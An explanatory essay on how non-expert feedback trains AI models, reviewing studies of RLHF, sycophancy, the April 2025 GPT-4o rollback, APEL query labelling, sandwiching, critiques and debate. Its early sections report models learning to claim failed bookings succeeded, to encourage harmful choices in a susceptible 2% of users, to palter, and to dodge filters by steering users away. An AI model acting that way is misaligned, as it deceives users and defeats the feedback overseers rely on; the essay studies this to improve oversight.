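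*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, the share of a model's responses receiving the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. On a test called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). This finding concerns the model's language and doesn't replicate the rise in false positives, because measuring that rise requires people to judge answers whose correctness is known.

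Wen and colleagues tested an automatic method that might have made up for the evaluators' mistakes by looking for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write sabotaged code.

### Simulated users and failed bookings

A chatbot usually has some information about its user, from the conversation or stored memories, whereas a model judged by paid evaluators has none about them. The chatbot can therefore learn to treat people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

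In one set of conversations, which closely resembles the booking example, the user asks for a booking and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The model started with normal safety training and rarely misled users. After several rounds of training on the ratings, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it discouraged the user from booking at all, or carried on as if it had not yet tried to book.

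In another set of experiments, users described personal problems, and some of them gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful choice. Even when only 2% of users rated this way, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful choices, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the susceptible users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues report that the result did not depend on this cue.

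A model that can tell the 2% of susceptible users from the other 98% loses no approval by treating them differently, so feedback from the majority doesn't prevent the harm. The harm is also hard to see in average approval. In an invented example, if approval among the 2% rose from 30% to 90%, overall approval would rise by just 1.2 points, which a developer might mistake for a small general improvement. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

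Williams and colleagues first tried using another language model to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model being trained stopped claiming false successes and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. They also tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, but it improved scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

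The researchers wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users would approve. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a model will learn to find and exploit such approval if it exists, but poor evidence of how many people give it. Williams and colleagues accept that much of the feedback is unrepresentative and that one of their four settings, in which users have a good experience after taking harmful advice, is unrealistic. They reply that a small minority of users giving such approval would be enough. They also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues as evidence that real people can be similarly misled.

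The booking result needs the fewest assumptions. It requires only that users can't see a tool's error and prefer good news, which is true of most people. Kongsilp's simulated customer-service test, in which customers thanked an assistant for work it had not done, had the same structure. The booking simulation leaves out feedback from travellers who later arrive at the airport and find they have no ticket. Products that ask for a rating only at the end of the chat also miss this feedback, but they could collect it by asking again after the trip.

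The models were fairly small, at most 27 billion parameters, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over longer conversations was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm, so the experiments don't show what a model trained with a better method would learn from months of contact with the same user.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

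The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its view, user feedback probably amplified the increase in sycophancy because it can favour agreeable replies.

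OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before the release. Its automatic tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' impressions and released the model.

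The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which replies users prefer. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably also reward it in the test. A test can reveal a flaw in the training signal only if it measures something else, such as an expert's judgement of a sample of replies.

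OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to try some updates with volunteers first.

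Unlike the experiments, the episode provides evidence from a real product with a very large number of users. But it is weak evidence about the thumbs data, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison of the update with and without the new signal.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, gives a more precise account of what happens when a developer adds such a signal. The signal was the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta's AI assistant. Only about one reply in a thousand receives one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight they gave to this prediction. All three were also trained on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety,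 based on experts' judgements.

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Average helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The models learned to overuse goodbyes because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. Replies containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average reply to have one. In one example, the second version answered a greeting by closing the conversation. The third sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who typed something unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This may be the more serious problem for users who can't check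 an answer, because people often leave out facts that the model needs.

Han and colleagues say the gain in hearts is compatible with maintaining helpfulness, and they report the fall in the helpfulness score as 16%. That percentage means little, because such scores have no natural zero. If the scores follow the usual formula for pairwise choices, a difference of 0.25 means that the experts would prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time. That loss is modest, but the gain was also small in absolute terms, at 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.

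Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the heart predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. But it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. The live test did not measure whether the replies became less accurate.

### When approval is the goal

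Some products have no correct answers for users to verify. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the models Meta trained to keep people engaged in chats with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4% in how much active users engaged.

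Even here, the main reward signal for training came from trained annotators who compared replies. The developers found users' reactions noisy despite heavy filtering, and they used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples.

With version 12, the one failure, the reward model mispredicted what users would like. It preferred version 12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, well above the usual range, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. Users' behavior in the live test exposed the mistake, as one measure of engagement was flat and the other fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning. In the ChatGPT update, by contrast, users did like the replies, so neither their reactions nor a limit of this kind would necessarily have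 revealed the flaw.

The same distinction applies to proposals to drop the reward model and train on users' reactions directly. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommendation system trained this way, and argues that direct signals reduce the risk of reward hacking, where a system exploits errors in its reward. In a live test, direct signals raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for a reward model. Dropping the reward model removes its prediction errors but not the users' errors, so a booking assistant trained directly on the ratings in the first example would still learn to report success every time.

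## Asking questions that a non-expert can answer

A traveller who cannot see the booking system cannot tell whether an assistant booked her flight, but she can tell whether the airline has emailed her a booking reference. Her answer about the email is better evidence than her rating of the assistant, because it depends on whether the booking exists and not on how the assistant described it. The user must know the answer to such a question, and the answer must usually be different when the output is wrong. A shopper's click on a translated title is also indirect evidence, but it is weak. Developers can also design questions to be as informative as possible.

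### Choosing a result instead of a program

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell et al., 2022) introduced APEL, a method for finding out which of several database queries is right by asking people who cannot read any of them. A query is a short program, usually written in SQL, that retrieves information from tables. Language models can write one from a request in ordinary English.

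One request in the study was "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets". A plausible but wrong query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns the names that appear in both lists. If Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, the query returns "Alice", although neither owns both. Even an expert could miss this error in the code, but anyone can see it in a table with a few rows.

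APEL uses such tables to identify the right query.

1. A language model writes many candidate queries for the request. Zhong and colleagues sampled up to 4,000 from Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and merged those that gave the same results on 1,000 random databases. They kept the 16 most common groups and used each group's share of the samples as its prior probability.
2. The system invents a small database on which likely candidates give different results.
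3. The user reads the request and the database, then picks the right result from up to six options or answers "none of the above".
4. The system uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the candidates that return the chosen result.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with a new database, stopping when one candidate's probability exceeds 90% or the user has answered three questions.

To create a database, the system generates many large random ones and keeps the one that best separates the candidates. It then repeatedly deletes 5% of the rows, trying to keep the database just as informative, until at most 30 remain. It copies individual values from a real database because random strings confused people.

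### One round in numbers

Suppose the model has written three queries, A, B and C, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On the invented database, B and C return the same result and A returns a different one. The user picks the right result 90% of the time. In this case, she picks the one that B and C return.

| Query | Prior | Chance of her answer if this query is right | Prior × chance | Posterior |
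|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 0.50, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior. A had the highest probability under the model, and after one answer it has the lowest. B is still one and a half times as likely as C, because both return the result she picked.

To separate B from C, the system needs a different database, which it chooses by expected information gain. It measures its uncertainty about the queries by their entropy,

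H = −Σ p log₂ p

which is 0 bits when one query is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The expected information gain of a database is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the user answers, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

Asking about the same database again would gain about 0.21 bits of information. Asking about a database where A and C give the same result and B gives a different one would gain about 0.53 bits, so the system asks about that one next. If the user picks B's result, the probability of B rises to 0.91 and the system stops asking questions.

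The repeated question probably provides even less than 0.21 bits. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but someone who misread a table once may well misread it the same way again.

### What the non-programmers achieved

Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had no SQL experience or computer science degree. After a 12-minute video tutorial, the students answered questions about 240 requests from Spider, a standard collection in which database experts had written a query for each request. The invented databases had eight rows on average. Two or three students typically worked on each request, and each student answered about two questions per request.

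The table compares the accuracy of Codex's most likely query, the query that APEL chose using the students' answers, and the experts' original query. The last column shows how often the candidates included a correct query.

| Difficulty of request | Codex alone | APEL with students | Original experts | Correct query among candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
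| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

The students picked the right result only 72% of the time. APEL reached 75% accuracy by combining several students' answers with the model's own probabilities and giving less weight to students who seemed unreliable. Accuracy was 67% when the researchers used one random student per request and eliminated every query that conflicted with that student's answers.

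The comparison with the experts needs some care because the experts wrote their queries without a model's help, and two of the researchers later decided which queries were correct by answering APEL's questions themselves. The researchers corrected 61 of the 240 queries, but they would have missed any error that the small databases did not reveal.

Many of the corrections are convincing, though, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed them. For the request "Who is the youngest person?", the expert's query returned only one person even when several shared the lowest age. Another query, meant to list singers with the number of concerts each had given, left out singers who had given none. Someone who has never seen SQL can notice both errors in the results.

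The method takes much more effort than giving a thumbs-up. A batch of 30 requests took one to two hours, or two to four minutes each, and some students found it so boring that they would not want to do it again. Developers could reasonably pay people to do this work, but in a product they would have to save such questions for requests where the candidates disagree and the answer matters.

### When small examples are not enough

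APEL can only choose among the queries the model has written. In the study, 12% of requests had no correct candidate. If every candidate makes the same mistake, they all return the same result on every database, so the system finds no disagreement to ask about. If the results differ, the user can answer "none of the above", but this doesn't provide the correct query.

The error must also be visible in an example that a person can work through. The students struggled with questions that required long sums, such as averaging eight nine-digit numbers. Some faults never appear in a small table. APEL checks only a query's result, not its speed or readability, so it could accept a query that returns the right eight rows but takes an hour on a real database.

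An invented example can also mislead people. A table that puts the United States in Asia makes people unsure whether to answer from the table or from what they know. Some requests have no single right result, such as "Count the number of friends Kyle has" when the table contains two Kyles.

APEL works partly because the request and the table contain everything the user needs to find the right result. This is usually not true of medical advice. If the woman with weak kidneys saw two doses for an invented patient, she would be no better at choosing between them than she was at judging her own dose.

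Zhong and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels but did not train a model on them. Correct labels should avoid rewarding convincing mistakes, but the study doesn't show how much these labels would improve a model or whether they would cost less than expert labels.

### Asking what the user meant

A system can also ask about the request itself. In *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a system that chooses questions by the same measure as APEL but asks what the user's words mean. If a user asks for employees who joined "after 2020", it may ask whether this includes people who joined during 2020.

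On 290 ambiguous requests from Spider, the resulting queries returned the right result 76.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% when the system chose its questions without considering how likely each interpretation was. For a second collection of requests, AmbiQT, the researchers took the users' replies from its annotations, which assumes that users always know what they meant.

A question about wording is quicker to answer than one about a table, but the user has to predict what each interpretation would do. One sample question even uses the symbols > and ≥. An APEL-style question would show two lists, only one of which includes an employee who joined in June 2020, and ask which list is right. Someone who has never thought about whether June 2020 counts may find it easier to decide when looking at an employee's name.

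Users can also supply the examples themselves. In *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023), people gave a system strings of characters and said whether each should match the pattern it had to infer. A few examples usually fit many patterns, so the researchers trained the system on the assumption that people choose helpful examples.

Suppose two patterns are equally likely. One accepts a's followed by b's, and the other also allows a final c. The user gives the example "ab", which fits both. If people who want the first pattern would always show "ab", while people who want the second would show "abc" two times out of three and "ab" otherwise, the example makes the first pattern three times as likely as the second. The first pattern's probability rises from 50% to 75%.

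In a test with 11 people and 340 patterns, this kind of training raised accuracy by 22.8 percentage points. The participants saw each target pattern in its formal notation, though, so they needed some technical knowledge. The method may also lead to wrong inferences about a novice who chooses an example only because it came to mind first.

### Questions before the work begins

For a large project such as a website, building many finished candidates is expensive, and an early misunderstanding can waste much of the work. Zhou and colleagues therefore have an assistant question the user before a model writes any code.

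The user starts with a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The assistant divides the project into a tree with five main branches: the product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), business rules and user experience. Each branch splits into smaller decisions, which the assistant covers one at a time with closed questions that ask the user to choose or rank options. The user can also answer "don't know" if she doesn't understand a question, or "don't care" if it doesn't matter to her.

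After each decision, the assistant summarises the user's answers and adds the summary to a running record of her preferences. It then revises the rest of the tree to fit that record. If she says that all recipes will be free, for example, it can drop later questions about payment. When the tree is complete, the assistant writes a requirements document that a coding model can follow.

The researchers tested this on 37 projects. For each one, they had a language model write a target document based on a real website, and treated that document as what the user wanted. The score is the share of the target's requirements that the assistant's document satisfied, as judged by another language model. The table compares the tree with free conversation and with coding tools that wrote a document straight from the short request.

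| Model | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 (Codex) | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 (Claude Code) | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 (Gemini CLI) | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The Codex in this table is a newer coding tool with the same name as the model in the APEL study.

Zhou and colleagues emphasise the 54% gain over free conversation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the five parts of the document count equally, the average scores are 0.53 for the tree and 0.40 for free conversation, a gain of about 31%. Free conversation was also a weak baseline, because with Gemini and Claude it scored lower than asking no questions.

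The gain over Claude Code was only 0.021, or about two extra requirements in every hundred, and a user might reasonably wonder whether that is worth answering a long series of questions. Claude Code had to work from the short request because the researchers could not simulate a longer conversation in it. With GPT-5, the gain over the coding tool was much larger, at 0.189.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model, simulated most of the non-expert users, with the target document as its hidden intention. On 272 test questions, it gave the same answer as human annotators 67.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 72.2% of the time. But the annotators also worked from a target document. Real users often have no detailed plan in mind, so they may be less consistent or change their minds when they see the options.

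The study's one real user was a non-expert hired to work through ten projects, also from given requirements. Scores rose as this person answered more questions, as they had with the simulated users. A sample of one can't show how much results vary between users.

### "Don't know" and "don't care"

Allowing people to say "don't know" can make their other answers much more informative. Suppose two options are equally likely to be right, and 60% of users know which one is. If the other 40% have to guess, 80% of all answers will be right, and the answers provide about 0.28 bits of information per user on average. If the people who don't know say so, every remaining answer is right, and the average rises to 0.6 bits per user, counting the 40% who gave no answer.

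This calculation assumes that people recognise when they don't know. In the medical study by Shekar and colleagues, people guessed who had written an answer, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a "don't know" button would not have removed many of those errors.

The APEL study shows why an option to say that a request cannot be answered from the data can be necessary. One database listed orchestras, their recording companies and the year each orchestra was founded. The request was "Which recording company was founded the earliest?", which the table cannot answer because it does not list when the companies were founded. The expert's query returned the recording company of the oldest orchestra. One student pointed out the problem in a comment box, but the method had no answer option for it.

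A system should treat the answers "don't know" and "don't care" differently. Suppose a woman with weak kidneys asks a chatbot for dosing instructions. If she doesn't care whether they come as a list or a paragraph, the chatbot can choose. If she doesn't know her latest blood test result, the chatbot shouldn't choose a value for her, because the right dose depends on it.

Language models may be poor substitutes for people in tests of whether non-experts can answer a question. Zhou and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 to simulate non-expert users partly because GPT-5 and the Claude model they tried would not answer "don't know" or "don't care" in that role. If a simulated user always has an answer, a developer can't use it to find out which questions are too hard.

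A recommended option can also hide a user's uncertainty. In one session, a real user was planning a tool to monitor website speed, and the assistant asked what should count as slow. The choices were the time until the main content appears, the time until the server starts to respond, and "not sure", which would let the system decide. The assistant recommended "not sure". The user replied "recommended" to this question and to another about how readily the tool should send alerts. A developer shouldn't count such replies as evidence of the user's preferences, because they mostly repeat the assistant's recommendations.

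Zhou and colleagues also used "don't care" answers to train the assistant. For each set of questions, its penalty was the share that simulated users answered with "don't care", so it learned to ask questions that mattered to them. With GPT-5 writing the documents, this raised the average score from 0.616 to 0.629. Adding rewards based on the target document raised it to 0.659.

This reward is attractive for users who can't judge the finished work, because it doesn't require them to. But people can be indifferent to things that matter. The owner of a recipe site may not care about backups until the recipes disappear, and an assistant trained to avoid questions that users are indifferent to could learn not to ask about backups.

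### What the user wants and what the system built

The tree of decisions helps a system learn what the user wants, but it does not check whether the finished product provides it. Another session with the real user was about a university website, and the final document required the site to encrypt stored passwords. A user can agree to this requirement and still be unable to tell whether the site meets it.

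Zhou and colleagues had a coding model build websites from the documents. When a language model scored the sites against the target requirements, those based on the tree scored 0.656, compared with 0.338 for those based on documents written without questions. This is good evidence that clearer requirements lead to websites with more of the wanted features, but weaker evidence that those features work correctly. The researchers leave detailed supervision of code to future work.

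They also warn that the running record may amplify an early misunderstanding. If the assistant wrongly concludes that the recipe site is for professional chefs, it may revise the remaining questions to suit chefs and write a consistent document for the wrong audience. Showing the user the record at intervals could help, as could showing her the preferences inferred from her edits.

With APEL, one answer can both clarify the request and test the query, because the query only has to return the right result. A website has to meet many requirements, but a developer could turn some of them into similar checks. For example, the owner could create an account, ask to reset the password and say whether the email arrived. Password encryption would still need a technical test, because the site looks the same to her with or without it.

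### Judging behaviour in other settings

Many people already judge AI-written code by running it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 22.5% of researchers' accounts of how they checked code mentioned inspecting its output, 16.2% looking at a plot, 19.4% reading the code, and only 7.5% comparing the result with a known one. *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026) found that students ran the code, plotted the results and often checked only whether the code "looked right". A few used code they did not fully understand.

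Running a program on whatever data is available may reveal little. For example, the faulty query about cats and dogs gives the right answer in any class where no two students share a first name. APEL avoids this by looking for a case in which the candidates disagree. A student could similarly ask for two independent versions of a simulation and look for starting conditions that produce different plots. She would still need to know enough physics to tell which plot was right.

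Websites and games are easier to judge this way, because much of what matters is visible. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public platform where people compare two AI-written programs by using them. The platform runs both programs and shows them side by side, so a user can click through two photo galleries instead of comparing their code. Neither program appears until both are ready, so that people don't favour the faster model.

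Over five months, the platform collected more than 14,000 conversations, and about 4,700 of them met the researchers' requirements for a usable vote. Most of the language models they tested as judges predicted these votes better when given the results of running the code as well as the code itself. But the votes record preference, and the researchers did not establish that people chose correct programs more often after running them. They advertised the platform in open-source communities and recruited 15 expert volunteers, so the voters probably knew more about programming than the public does.

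People who see only a description of what a program does can miss faults that take no technical knowledge to recognize. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals written explanations of AI-generated data analyses. They warned the participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered bonuses for reporting the most useful faults.

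In the first survey, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. Most also missed that an analysis of peaks in sales had ignored the season. In a second survey, eight of nine noticed the pricing mistake when the explanation set out each step separately, but only four of nine did when it also listed technical alternatives.

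Some participants asked for concrete results instead. One chief marketing officer complained that there was "no data or illustration to back up the results". A chart with a single point at $1,000 would probably have made the pricing error obvious. But Virk and Liu did not test this, and a chart of the sales peaks alone would not have reminded anyone about holidays.

Legal rules can also be easier to judge by their consequences. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models turn ten provisions of EU law into logical rules. Software then searched for combinations of facts on which two versions of the same provision gave different verdicts, and another model rewrote some of these as short factual scenarios. Versions that looked alike often gave different verdicts on many cases. In one scenario, police used AI to sort people by race from biometric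 data. The models split evenly over whether the EU's AI Act prohibits this, and legal commentators are also split.

Vernie and Grabmair intend their scenarios for legal experts, because deciding what a law means requires legal knowledge. A contract is partly different, since the parties decide what they want it to do. Suppose two drafts of the business owner's clause nine give different results when a flood delays a delivery by ten days. The owner can say whether he wants to pay the supplier, and his answer helps choose between the drafts. He would still need a lawyer to tell him whether a court would read the clause the same way.

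## Helping users check an answer before they judge it

Some outputs have no visible result that a non-expert can test. The business owner can say whether he wants to pay a supplier after a flood, but he can't tell whether clause nine requires him to. A developer can give him an aid for checking the clause, such as the model's reasons, a source, a second model's objections or an argument between two models. The aid should lower his false positive rate without making him reject more good answers, but a bad aid only makes him more confident.

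### Questioning the model

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first sandwiching experiment, which used the simplest aid available, a conversation with the model itself. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. Another group had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Everyone answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it.

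| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The conversations closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions and 63% on the stories.

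Participants found several ways to test the chatbot. On the exam questions, they asked for definitions and separate facts before asking for an answer. They also asked about each option in a new conversation to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself, much as a blind user might compare several descriptions of one image. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked for it in the text. They learned to trust the chatbot's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

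They could learn this partly because the researchers showed them the correct answer after each question, which a patient asking about a dose doesn't get. The results also come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded one person from each group for doing too well alone (84% and 89%) to count as a non-expert. Even with the chatbot, the group's combined answers to exam questions were wrong 19% of the time when they had the highest possible confidence.

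The participants may also have done less checking than the scores suggest. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the exam conversations and found that those ending in a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 participant messages compared with 5.6 for those ending in a wrong answer. They suspect that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. Harder questions may simply have taken longer to discuss, but a rough calculation supports the suspicion. People who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score 57.2% alone. If they kept the answers they knew and copied the model's direct answer to everything else, they would score 75.6%, almost exactly the participants' actual score.

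The same calculation for the stories gives 72%, somewhat below the 76.8% that people achieved. Looking up quotations may have helped there, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

Users who defer whenever they don't know give the developer no information about the answers they can't judge. Their knowledge also adds less as models become able to supply more of it.

### Explanations

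An explanation can help users spot an error if it contradicts itself or assumes something false about them. The woman with weak kidneys would notice if the chatbot's explanation assumed her kidneys were healthy. But a model can also write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and the rise in false positives after RLHF suggests that training on approval makes such explanations more convincing. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which simple explanations generally made people trust an AI system too much, so the person and system performed worse together.

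Experience with a system doesn't necessarily correct this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. In the early conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one. When people learned after each conversation whether their answer was correct, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

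The questions were unusually tricky. Students in a preliminary test answered 47% correctly, slightly below chance, so participants often had to give up a wrong intuition to accept a correct explanation. The result still applies to many situations in which users give feedback, because people who can't check an answer usually don't find out straight away that it was wrong.

### Evidence and confirmation bias

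Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which people knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Ordinary chatbot users are in a similar position, which encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Each question had two options, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. When the researchers asked the model the questions directly, it answered exactly three-quarters of them correctly.

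In one experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. The researchers taught them the questioning strategies that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues. Half also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation.

Participants' accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The arguments did help on questions the model had got wrong, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned. They also made people less confident in the model generally, which made their stated probabilities less accurate, since the model was usually right. Offering a £6 bonus had no significant effect.

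Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 occasions when the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these conversations, they drew out contradictions or combined useful information from the answers to several questions. In another 20, the chatbot simply switched to the right answer and argued for it. Looking for contradictions won't reveal an error that a model repeats consistently.

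The other experiment allowed much more thorough checking. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave an initial probability for each option, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave new probabilities, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

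| Group | Accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| No AI help (ten people) | 73% | 12 points |

The research questions didn't help. In the first wave, participants who received them did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% and 74%). In the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and added a bonus of $15 per correct answer, there was no significant difference. One reason may be the quality of the questions. Experts reviewed those GPT-4 wrote about its wrong answers and judged only 28 of 72 likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

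After searching, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the searches had some value. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman that the kidneys remove her medicine from the blood and that she may take 500 milligrams. She looks up the first claim and finds that it is true. This should not change her confidence in the dose, because the claim about the kidneys would be true whichever dose was right.

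Two of the ten people who worked without AI help scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers seems to have pulled everyone towards the model's own score of 75%. If all 106 people had copied GPT-4, they would have got the same score and the standard deviation would have been zero. The answers probably helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, but ten people working alone are too few to establish this.

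Why the two best judges succeeded is less clear. The researchers give an example log in which a person had to choose between the Lojban words "klaku" and "krixa" for "cry". The person searched for both words together, then opened a dictionary entry that defined "krixa" as crying out, yelling or howling. This evidence was useful because it distinguished between the two options. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 72 logs from the two best judges, but it did no better than GPT-4o answering directly.

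### Criticism from another model

A critique points out a possible error so that the user doesn't have to find it herself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two earlier studies of critiques. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for code written by models. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write better critiques but produce outputs that are harder to criticise. Critiques can also report faults that don't exist.

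Invented faults matter most when most answers are right. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct, and a critic finds a fault in 70% of the wrong answers but also invents one in 20% of the correct ones. A user who believes every criticism would reject 14 wrong answers and 16 correct ones. She would judge 78 answers correctly, two fewer than if she had approved everything.

Her approvals are still better training data with the critic, because 91% of the answers she approves are correct, compared with 80% without it. Elasky and colleagues argue that wrongly approving an answer harms training more than wrongly rejecting one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a wrong rejection only withholds a reward. The user might disagree if the critic repeatedly persuaded her to reject correct medical advice.

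Some criticisms are much easier to check than others. A user can check the criticism that a program crashes when a customer's name contains an apostrophe by entering such a name, but she needs another source to check the criticism that a dose doesn't account for how two medicines interact.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue for different answers while a person or a weaker model decides who is right. In training, a debater earns a reward when the judge chooses its answer. The judge can know far less than the debaters, because each debater has an incentive to point out the other's mistakes.

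The case for debate is that a debater defending a false answer has to keep it consistent with every fact the opponent can bring up, while the opponent needs to expose only one contradiction. If a debater claims that 500 milligrams is safe for the woman with weak kidneys, the opponent can quote the line of the leaflet that gives a lower limit for patients like her. To judge the claim, she needs to understand that line but not how to calculate a dose.

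Debate can reward honesty even if the judge is sometimes wrong. If she chooses the true answer with probability q, a debater's average reward is q for arguing for the truth and 1 − q for arguing for the falsehood, so honesty is the better strategy whenever q is above 0.5. But q must be above 0.5 for each kind of question that a debater can recognise. If q is 0.65 for 80% of questions and 0.3 for the rest, the judge is right 58% of the time overall, but training rewards arguing for the falsehood on one question in five.

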